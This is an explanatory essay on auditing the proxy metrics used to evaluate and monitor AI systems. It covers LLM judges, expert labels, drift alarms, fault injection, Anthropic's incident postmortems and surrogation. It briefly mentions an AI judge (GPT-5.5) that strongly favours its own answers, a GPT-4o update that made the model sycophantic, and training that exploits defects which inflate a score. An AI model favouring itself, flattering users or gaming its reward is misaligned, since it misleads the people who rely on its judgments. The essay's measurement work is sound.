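The algorithm keeps scoring the leading option and its closest rival until their confidence intervals separate. These intervals stay valid however often someone checks them. With 10% of cases audited, the algorithm chose the best of three ways to classify support tickets in all 40 runs. That test was easy because the three were about equally accurate and the winner led by 17 points on a score that penalised long output. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the algorithm identified GPT-4 as the best of six models in only 32% of runs. A third test compared six designs for a ticket queue, two of which tied for best and led the next by about 1.5 points. The algorithm picked one of these two in 75% of runs with about 6% of cases audited, and in 85% with half audited. Every run used all 500 of its evaluations before the intervals separated,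 so the guarantee of a correct choice did not apply. An operator in that position should report that the evidence does not yet separate the options.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a confident reversal with real models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. A judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting such scores with the judge's error rates. The standard formula is

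true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of answers that the judge accepts, q₁ the share of right answers it accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. For example, if a judge accepts 60% of answers, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, true accuracy is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%.

Fiedler estimated the error rates from one labelled set and applied them to both models, which increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The judge's error rates in fact differed greatly between the models. The correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, whose right and wrong answers the judge could barely tell apart. With separate labels for each model, the PPI++ method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. An operator should therefore label cases from every version being compared, and should distrust the size of any corrected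 difference when the judge is this weak.

### How well automated judges agree with experts

Studies usually use *Cohen's kappa* to measure agreement, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Experts also disagree with one another, so the natural comparison for a proxy's agreement with experts is the experts' agreement with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated grader with physicians who applied the same detailed criteria to medical answers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges of scientific reasoning with five experts. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tested a judge of suggested improvements to user interfaces, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026)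 tested judges of AI agents' plans for experiments.

| Study | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* | 0.48, or 0.59 with a newer model | 0.72 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* (correlations, not kappa) | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |

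The confidence intervals in *Beyond Accuracy* overlap, so the gap it reports may be smaller than it looks. Still, the pattern fits *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which used the same five judges and three human raters for several kinds of grading. The judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on a verifiable criterion, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective ones. Even within the medical study, the grader's kappa fell to 0.70 when it had to decide whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient, and the physicians also agreed least on that.

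A grader that agrees closely with the labels on one system's answers may still be unreliable for ranking several systems. Zhao and colleagues used their grader to compare ten systems but checked it only on answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their agreement figure of 0.86 would not show a bias for or against any of the other nine.

Studies that compare several systems are less encouraging. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems, mostly to real questions from doctors. Three of the systems then judged the same pairs of answers. They generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, the average correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro,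 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the judges gave −0.07. With only four systems to rank, swapping one or two places changes these figures a lot.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five judges against user votes on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. All five agreed poorly with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22. But the rankings from two of the judges correlated at 0.89 with the ranking from the votes, whereas another judge's ranking correlated at only 0.17. Like Meta's nonpayment model, the two judges with the higher correlation were unreliable for single cases but good in aggregate. The reference for each pair was a single user's vote, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the votes.

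### Errors in the expert labels

The expert's verdict is also a proxy. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so replacing a few unusually harsh graders would change little. About 82% of the variation was specific to the case and explained by neither the physician nor the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving experts fuller information may help, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

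Such errors limit how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose two equally accurate experts make independent mistakes and disagree in 22.5% of cases. Each must be right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.775. A perfect judge would therefore agree with either expert only about 87% of the time. A judge that had learned the experts' mistakes could score higher. A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with one another may be following their consensus, and is not necessarily more accurate than they are.

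Label errors distort estimates most when violations are rare. In the review-queue example, experts labelled ten of 500 unflagged items as violations. If five of those ten labels were wrong, the estimated prevalence would fall from 3.2% to 2.2%. An auditor should therefore ask a second expert to check the few labels that affect the estimate most.

Comparisons between versions are more robust to random mistakes. If experts wrongly reject 10% of good answers and wrongly accept 10% of bad ones, whichever version wrote them, a true difference of five points shrinks to four, but the better version still scores higher. Errors that depend on the version are more dangerous, for example when experts are more forgiving of fluent answers. Hiding which version wrote an answer stops experts from favouring a name, but they can still favour a style. Ao and colleagues treat expert audits as the truth in their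 proofs, and acknowledge that reviewers' preferences for certain styles could distort the audits.

Expert labels are still useful as a check, because an expert and a judge usually err for different reasons, and an expert can look up facts or ask for a second opinion. But an expert who reads a support chat can tell only whether the advice was correct, not whether the customer's problem went away, so the operator also needs to make follow-up calls to a random subset of the customers in the labelled sample.

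## Testing whether a metric would notice that the system has broken

A labelled sample measures how accurate a proxy was on the cases that experts checked. Operators also rely on proxies to warn them when a system breaks. A metric's *sensitivity to faults* is the chance that it moves far enough to trigger a response when the outcome worsens. This chance depends on the fault's type, size and duration, so a metric that is sensitive to one fault may miss another.

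On most days the metrics on a dashboard don't change, and staff take this as a sign that the system is working. Suppose one release in ten contains a serious fault, and a metric raises a false alarm after 5% of the others.

| Sensitivity to the fault | Chance of a fault when the metric stays steady |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the last row, the metric moves as often after a sound release as after a faulty one, so the chance of a fault stays at one in ten after a steady reading. This was true of OpenAI's evaluations before the GPT-4o update, because none of them measured sycophancy. An operator who doesn't know the metric's sensitivity can't tell which row applies.

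### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September that year. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally inserted unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. An older workaround had hidden this third bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

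Anthropic monitored benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small "canary" groups first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

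Anthropic learned of the faults from users' complaints. In early August the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, but by the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. A canary test of the original release would have had little chance of catching this bug, because most of the damage came from a later change to another part of the system.

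### How an average hides a serious fault

Anthropic has not published how much the misrouting lowered the quality of an affected answer. Suppose it cut the success rate from 80% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points, to 79.84%. The number of requests needed in each of two groups, one from before the fault and one from after it, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

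where p is the normal success rate and d is the drop, both written as fractions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With p = 0.8, this is about 2.5/d².

| Requests compared | Share affected | Drop in success | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, early August | 0.8% | 0.16 points | 980,000 |
| All traffic, worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | 2,450 |
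| A server pool where half the requests are affected | 50% | 10 points | 250 |
| Affected requests only | 100% | 20 points | 63 |

The share of affected requests rises twentyfold between the first two rows, and the sample needed falls by a factor of 400. These figures assume the operator knows whether each request succeeded. An automated judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones would reduce every measured drop by two fifths, and the first row would need about 2.9 million requests.

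*Slicing* means calculating the metric separately for each server, software version or type of request, which prevents healthy traffic from diluting the fault. The formula gives a somewhat low number for the last row, where the exact number is nearer 80. At 0.8% of traffic, 80 affected requests arrive within the first 10,000 requests, so an operator who compared the right slice could find the fault with about a hundredth of the data.

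It is hard to know in advance which slice to use. If the misrouting had nothing to do with location, slicing by customers' country would leave the drop at about 0.16 points in every country. Slicing by version isolates a fault that arrived with a new release, but if the fault affects only one session in ten, the new version's success rate falls by two points and each group needs about 6,300 requests to detect the drop.

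Checking many slices also creates false alarms. With 100 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 99% chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. Dividing the 5% among the slices raises the number of affected requests needed to detect a fault from about 80 to 190, which is still far fewer than the average requires. However, a fault that harms every slice slightly is easier to find in the pooled data, so an operator can test both the individual slices and the pooled data. In simulations of language models tested on several tasks, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) found that a pooled test had the most power when all tasks got worse equally, while a test based on the largest drop did best when only one task got worse.

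Breaking the metric down by user is also useful. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had much worse service than you would expect from the average. Stickiness also makes failures cluster, so the requests are not independent and the sample sizes above are too small.

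### Three product changes in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | What the checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much faster responses |
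| After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | No fault found in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing |

Anthropic's evaluations did show a small loss of quality from the first of the three Claude Code changes, and Anthropic accepted it in exchange for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right to report that Anthropic's evaluations and staff use caught none of the three. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, but that disagreement is about what the outcome should be, not how sensitive the metric is.

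The second change shows a failure of detection more clearly. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, so tests that run without a long pause would not trigger it. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Investigators took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

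The third fault, a length limit in the model's instructions, went undetected because the evaluations were too narrow. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. If we read this as a fall from 80% to 77%, we would need about 2,800 tasks per version to detect it, according to the formula. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number, because only tasks whose result changes help measure the difference. If 6.5% of tasks go from success to failure and 3.5% go the other way, about 870 tasks are enough. Adding tasks would not help if the length limit did not affect that kind of task.

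In this case, too, users noticed first. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm everything in her analysis, though the symptoms fit the causes the report identified. Her metric tracked the agent's behaviour step by step, so it could change even in sessions where the agent eventually finished the task.

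### What a drift alarm can detect

Many operators use a *drift alarm*, which compares recent inputs with a reference set and fires when the two differ. It needs no labels, so it can run every day. But it cannot detect a change in the right answers if the inputs stay the same.

Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the support assistant. Customers ask the same questions in the same words, and the assistant gives the same answers, which are now wrong. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any number calculated from them alone, even when the right answers change. This includes a fixed model's outputs and confidence scores, because the model calculates them from the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) changed only the relation between inputs and right answers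 in two test domains, and none of the label-free measures changed at all. This follows mathematically, so adding more monitors of this kind would not help. In practice, the inputs often change at the same time as the right answers, and then an alarm may still go off.

Drift alarms can also fire when nothing has changed. A common one is the *population stability index* (PSI), which divides an input's range into bins and calculates

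PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share of recent cases in bin i and eᵢ is the share of reference cases. Operators often treat a value above 0.2 as drift. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n cases. At n = 50 this is 0.18, almost at the threshold, so a system with many inputs will raise an alarm nearly every day.

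Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no drift. The population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, raised a false alarm on fewer than one of the 30 days at every batch size, and detected large shifts up to 90% of the time. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, also raised few false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts. Singh recommends correcting for the number of tests to reduce false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without the correction.

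### Whether drift alarms predict lost accuracy

An alarm that correctly detects a change in the inputs may still be a poor guide to accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that looks for tumours in microscope images. They compared images from two hospitals with a reference set from three others, which used a different scanner. All four measures of drift rose well above normal at both hospitals. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the second, even though one of the drift measures was twice as high at the second as at the first.

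The model's confidence was more informative. It fell at the hospital where accuracy fell and rose at the other. The researchers divided each hospital's images into 20 batches and found the same pattern in every batch. But batches from the same hospital share a scanner and staining, so the evidence amounts to two cases.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, had earlier tested a drift detector on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The detector responded to the arrival of COVID-19, although the classifier's average AUC across 14 conditions stayed roughly stable. The researchers still consider such alarms useful as a reason to measure performance again, particularly when labels are expensive. Detection also depended on sample size. When they raised the proportion of male patients, the detector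 needed 4,000 images and a 40% increase to reach significance, and it never reached significance with 500 images.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan et al., 2025) found a closer connection between alarms and harm. The study used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Its alarm compared the model's outputs instead of the raw inputs. The alarm flagged changes in patients' age, where they had come from, the type of hospital and the use of two laboratory tests, but not differences in sex or an upgrade to a third test. The model performed worse under the shifts the alarm flagged, sometimes severely so for particular groups. After the change in one blood test, for example, the AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The alarm found nothing for the COVID-19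 period as a whole, but a rolling two-week window showed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over time can therefore hide a fault, as averaging over requests can. The paper reports performance losses mainly for shifts the alarm caught, so these results do not establish how many harmful changes it missed.

The most direct test of sensitivity uses shifts known to be harmful. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared several monitors on three such shifts. The table shows how often four of them raised an alarm after 50 unlabelled cases, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

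| Monitor | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Box Shift Detection (compares model outputs) | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier test (tries to tell old inputs from new) | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron (measures disagreement between models) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M (also measures disagreement) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier test was the best monitor for heart disease records but useless for photographs, so a vendor's figure from one kind of data is weak evidence of how a monitor will do on another. D3M, the researchers' own method, generates many plausible variants of the model and raises an alarm when some variant disagrees with the original unusually often. On a hospital dataset whose inputs changed over several years while the model's performance fell only slightly, D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. But disagreement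 between models also depends only on the inputs, so D3M would have missed the change in the refund policy too.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some tools go further and estimate the accuracy itself. A classifier usually attaches a probability to each answer, and if these probabilities are well calibrated, their average is the expected accuracy. For three answers with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, the expected accuracy is 80%. Because models are often overconfident, the operator first uses older labelled cases to work out how to correct the scores, then applies the same correction to new, unlabelled cases.

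*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for estimating a model's performance. It makes a separate adjustment for each category of answer, because models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. Across three image-classification tasks, including one on skin lesions, its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.09 points on average, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. For outlining structures in medical scans, scored by overlap with an expert's outline, the average error was 3.44 points for the heart and 7.74 for the brain and prostate. In the classification tasks, its estimates of precision (the share of cases assigned to a category that truly belong there) were off by 24.1 points.

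An error of three points is small enough to reveal a collapse like the one at Guan and Zhou's first hospital, but it is about as large as the whole drop in the misrouting example at its worst hour. The method also assumes that a given level of confidence still implies the same chance of being right. After the refund policy changes, the assistant is as confident as before, so the estimate does not change. Li and colleagues state that no method can identify accuracy from unlabelled data without such an assumption, and they recommend checking a small labelled sample after a severe shift. Reweighting old labelled cases to resemble current traffic does not avoid the problem, because it usually assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers has stayed the same (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

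### Replaying past incidents

One way to measure a metric's sensitivity is to recalculate the metric from the logs of each past incident and record whether and when it would have crossed its threshold. Running the same calculation over ordinary weeks gives the false-alarm rate. If the metric would have crossed its threshold three weeks after the first complaints, it has some value for diagnosis but little as a warning.

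Anthropic replayed part of the Claude Code incident this way, giving its automated code reviewer the changes that had introduced the faults. With access to all the relevant code, a reviewer running on Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, while one running on the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is good evidence that the newer reviewer can detect such a bug, but it covers only one bug and does not show how often the reviewer flags correct code.

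Most organisations have few incidents to replay. A metric that catches three out of three could still have a sensitivity of only 37%, because a metric with that sensitivity would catch all three about 5% of the time. Recorded incidents are also only those that somebody discovered, and the faults that nobody noticed may be harder to detect. Finally, staff often design new metrics around the last failure, so incidents that the designers did not use are a fairer test. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, which would presumably catch a replay of the bug that inspired it.

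### Breaking a copy on purpose

Deliberately introduced faults can supply the missing cases. Software engineers use a version of this called *mutation testing*, in which they insert small faults into a program. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) explains that they consider a set of tests effective if it exposes those faults. An operator can test a monitor the same way by inserting faults into a copy of the system that serves no customers. For the support assistant, suitable faults would be an outdated refund policy, a weaker model answering 1% of requests, or the loss of a conversation's history after an hour's pause.

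The faults should be realistic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of cloud software, distinguishes between faults that prevent a service from starting and small defects that let it keep running in an inconsistent state. Any dashboard will show the first kind, but Anthropic's incidents were of the second kind. The study also recommends checking whether the test traffic activates the altered code and whether this has an observable effect. For example, if the test conversations never pause for an hour, the history fault never occurs, so a steady metric doesn't show whether the metric would detect that fault.

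For a proxy audit, the operator should confirm with labelled cases that the injected fault worsens the outcome, because if it does no harm, the metric should stay steady. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) keeps only faults with a measurable effect. It also estimates its test's false-positive rate by comparing pairs of fault-free models that differ only in their random starting point and measuring the share of pairs that the test flags.

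Varying the size of a fault shows how large it must be before the metric responds. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of noticing that a provider has changed its model, using 290 copies of five language models altered by slight retraining, adding noise or deleting some of the weights. A benchmark of 100 algebra questions reliably detected deletions of about one weight in 16. A simpler test, which sends the letter "x" and checks whether the probabilities of the next piece of text have changed, detected deletions of one in 1,024. Hourly checks for a year would cost $332 with the benchmark and $0.14 with the simpler test. But the simpler test detects any change, including an improvement, so an operator would still need a second measurement to learn whether the answers had become worse.

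A monitor that detects shifts in one population may miss them in another. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced 48 shifts into data for clinical risk models, and its monitor detected 40 of them, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients. It detected all 16 shifts in one cohort, 15 of 16 in another and nine of 16 in the third.

A copy without customers cannot test metrics that depend on customers' reactions, such as ratings or repeat contact. Replays help with these metrics, and so can briefly making the system slightly worse for a small random group of real users, as in Bing's experiment with worse search results. Such an experiment is hard to justify where a wrong answer could injure someone.

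### Sampling the cases that raised no alarm

Replays and injected faults test only for failures that someone has thought of. To find others, an operator has to examine cases that the system seems to have handled correctly. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that report X-rays as normal without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists then can't notice, as they ordinarily would, when they disagree with the AI. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal, because staff report too few incidents for an operator to rely on incident reports alone.

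If the AI wrongly clears 1% of those X-rays, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Finding none in 300 suggests that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean 100 missed abnormalities in every 10,000 normal results. The follow-up of contained chats in the support example was the same kind of check. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes such direct checks as more suitable for scheduled audits than for live alarms, because labels take time to collect.

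### What false alarms cost

An operator can make almost any metric more sensitive by lowering its threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose a daily metric has an 80% chance of detecting a fault on any given day when its false-alarm rate is 5%. If the errors are normally distributed, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% a day lowers the chance of detection to 27%.

| Threshold | False alarms per year | Days of faulty service per year before an alarm |
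|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 5 |
| High | 0.4 | 15 |

The low threshold prevents about ten days of faulty service but causes about 18 needless investigations. That is worthwhile if a day of faulty service is worse than roughly two needless investigations, which is probably true for a hospital's risk model but may not be for a film recommender. *KAISEN* similarly avoids recommending a default threshold. At one setting, its monitor raised 27 false alarms, all in a single cohort. A stricter setting raised none in that cohort but would leave a failing model in use for longer.

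This comparison assumes that staff investigate every alarm. Under the low threshold, only about one alarm in five or six signals a real fault, and Singh warns that engineers may begin to ignore or disable alerts. If they ignored half of them, the daily chance of acting on a fault would fall from 80% to 40%, and the five days of faulty service would become ten. An operator can reduce this risk by responding to a first alarm with a small check, such as labelling 50 recent cases from the affected slice, and starting a full investigation only if those cases are worse than usual.

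## Making the audit of metrics a standing practice

Most audits test a proxy once, for one use. Afterwards the system changes, staff leave, and people start using the proxy for decisions that nobody tested it for. An operator can limit this by keeping a short written record for each proxy and making one person responsible for it.

### The audit record for containment

The company with the support assistant now has enough results to write such a record.

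| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The customer no longer has the problem, thanks to the assistant or to staff, and confirms this by phone a week later |
| Claim | A change that raises containment also raises the share of all problems solved |
| Permitted uses | Weekly dashboard. Launch decisions only together with follow-up calls to customers of both versions. Never bonuses or training |
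| Evidence for the claim | Containment and solved problems moved in the same direction in five past experiments |
| Evidence against it | The latest version raised containment by eight points and lowered solved problems by about ten |
| Known blind spots | Customers who give up; wrong advice that customers discover later; changes larger than four points |
| Companion metrics | Repeat contact within 48 hours; follow-up calls about a random sample of contained chats |
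| Next test | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the refund rules, the products or the route to an employee change |
| Result that retires it | For launches: a randomised test in which containment rises and solved problems clearly fall. For the dashboard: containment stays steady when staff insert a fault that they know to be harmful |

The latest version has met the condition for launches, so containment can no longer justify a launch by itself. The follow-up calls that replace it are practical for detecting large declines. About 260 calls per version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of problems solved from 83% to 73%. The same chance of detecting a two-point fall would take about 5,800 calls per version.

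Adding the latest version to the five earlier experiments changes the slope of the fitted line from 0.57 to −0.70. One distant point has so much influence that neither slope is a good guide to the next change. The team could reasonably narrow its claim to changes of up to four points, since no earlier experiment went further. But if it explains away every bad result this way, it will never have to admit that the metric failed. It should date each revision and test the narrower claim only on later experiments.

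Companion metrics need a justification too, because each one takes up attention. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), a study of scores for the steps an AI agent takes, applies a rule from psychological testing that a new measure is worth adding only if it improves prediction over the measures already available. Suppose the company follows up 1,000 contained chats and finds that 680 ended in a solution. Customers contacted the company again after 10% of the solved chats and 40% of the others. The solution rate is then 35% for chats with a repeat contact and 76% for the rest, so repeat contact improves prediction over containment alone. Now suppose that chats with an annoyed tone have a solution rate of 55%, compared with 71% for other chats, but that tone makes no difference among chats with the same repeat-contact status. Tone would then fail the test, because it doesn't improve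 prediction once repeat contact is known.

Satisfaction ratings can also miss errors that customers discover later. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away, and may learn much later whether a mechanic repaired their brakes correctly. If the assistant wrongly promises a customer a refund, the customer may still leave the top rating. The follow-up call will also miss the error if it comes before the refund is due, so the company should time the call by the type of problem.

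The record needs a date for retesting because a relation can change while the old data still show a strong one. In one of Chen's simulations, an analyst fits a surrogate index to 50,000 historical observations in which each unit of the surrogate adds 0.5 to the outcome. The slope then rises by up to 0.4 before the experiment begins. The treatment still works entirely through the surrogate, but an analyst who uses 0.5 when the true slope is 0.9 will estimate only 56% of the effect, and more historical data would not help. Manheim recommends setting a date or interval for routine re-evaluation and listing events that should trigger an earlier one.

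A regular meeting can keep these dates from slipping. An article published by INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, describes a "Metric Tension Review" that a money-transfer company held every two months. Each team brought one metric that looked good but had a hidden problem, such as a questionable definition. The reviews uncovered bugs and led the company to reset its goals several times. The article is one participant's recollection and gives no counts, but the format is easy to copy.

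### More evidence for more pressure

The record lists permitted uses separately because evidence that is enough for a dashboard may be far too little for a training reward.

| Use | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Dashboard | Checks on a random labelled sample, and proof that the metric moves when staff insert harmful faults |
| Launch decision | All of that, plus randomised experiments that measured the outcome, including some harmful changes and some that resemble the one now proposed |
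| Training target | All of that, plus outcome measurements at several stages of training, using a check that never influences the training |

The earlier example of rare defects that inflate a score shows how fast the requirement grows. Suppose an operator wants at most a 5% chance that a pool of n candidates contains a defective one. The share of defective candidates must then be below about 0.05/n. If the operator examines m random candidates and finds no defect, the 95% upper limit on that share is about 3/m. So m must be at least 60n, which is 600 defect-free checks for choosing among ten versions and 600,000 for choosing among 10,000. Nobody will examine 600,000 candidates by hand, and training can search through more than that. When a metric is a training target, operators therefore have to measure the outcome on what the training produces.

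### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

People can lose sight of the outcome even when nobody is trying to cheat. A manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may come to treat the survey score as satisfaction itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, called this *surrogation*. It differs from gaming because someone who games a metric knows that it no longer tracks the goal.

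Two experiments compared people paid on a single measure of a strategic goal with people paid on several measures of the same goal. Those paid on a single measure had a stronger tendency to make decisions as though the measure were the goal. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure had a cost, so greed cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers' explanation is that people faced with a vague goal replace it with a number that comes to mind more easily.

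A later experiment shows why it matters to rule out self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant and choose among nine ways of cutting costs. All nine kept water quality within the acceptable range but could harm vulnerable residents. Half the participants received a fixed amount and half received 20% of the savings. On the nine-point scale, where higher numbers indicate more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a gap of about one standard deviation. But participants with the bonus earned more by saving more, so even someone who understood that savings were not the whole goal could have made the same choice. The experiment therefore cannot separate surrogation from self-interest.

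Removing a metric from the bonus scheme may not stop managers from treating it as if it were the thing it is meant to measure. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure led managers to do this even when their pay did not depend on it. This is a reason to audit the metrics shown on dashboards as well as those tied to pay.

Other experiments tested ways to reduce the tendency. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. Taking part in the deliberation without making the choice had no detectable effect. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that more flexible measurement systems helped in a fast-changing business environment when investment decisions had opportunity costs. None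 of these experiments involved AI systems, but they suggest that support managers should help decide what counts as a solved problem, and that a presentation about the limits of containment is unlikely to achieve much.

### Manheim's remedies and what they cost

Manheim discusses several ways to make metrics harder to exploit, and each of them makes something else worse.

The most obvious defence against gaming is to use several metrics. A team can raise containment by hiding the button for reaching an employee, but that won't raise the number of customers who confirm by phone that their problem was solved. Adding even a rough measure of a neglected goal also helps, because a goal that isn't measured gets no weight, like science and art in a school that judges itself only on reading and arithmetic. But with more metrics, staff find it harder to know what to work on, and someone has to find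 out how each new metric could be gamed. Extra metrics also achieve little if one trick works on all of them, as when a school tests pupils in more subjects and they cheat in every test.

Keeping a metric secret prevents people from aiming at it, as with the blind metric in the research-loop experiment. This works only if people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the measure. It also wears off, since staff can infer the measure from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore considers secret metrics most useful when an organisation uses each only once, like a fresh exam paper.

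Randomisation makes gaming less profitable. Suppose the company bases each quarter's bonus on one of three measures, including containment, and draws the measure by lot after the quarter ends. The expected reward for a trick that raises only containment then drops by two thirds, but so does the reward for any honest improvement that shows up only in containment. Employees may also resent having their pay depend on a draw.

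An organisation can also choose its measures after seeing what people did, and ignore any that someone has gamed. But this lets reviewers pick measures that justify a decision they have already made, and it delays feedback. Manheim suggests fixing the list of measures in advance and letting reviewers only drop or reweight items on it. An uninvolved third party could decide which items to drop or reweight.

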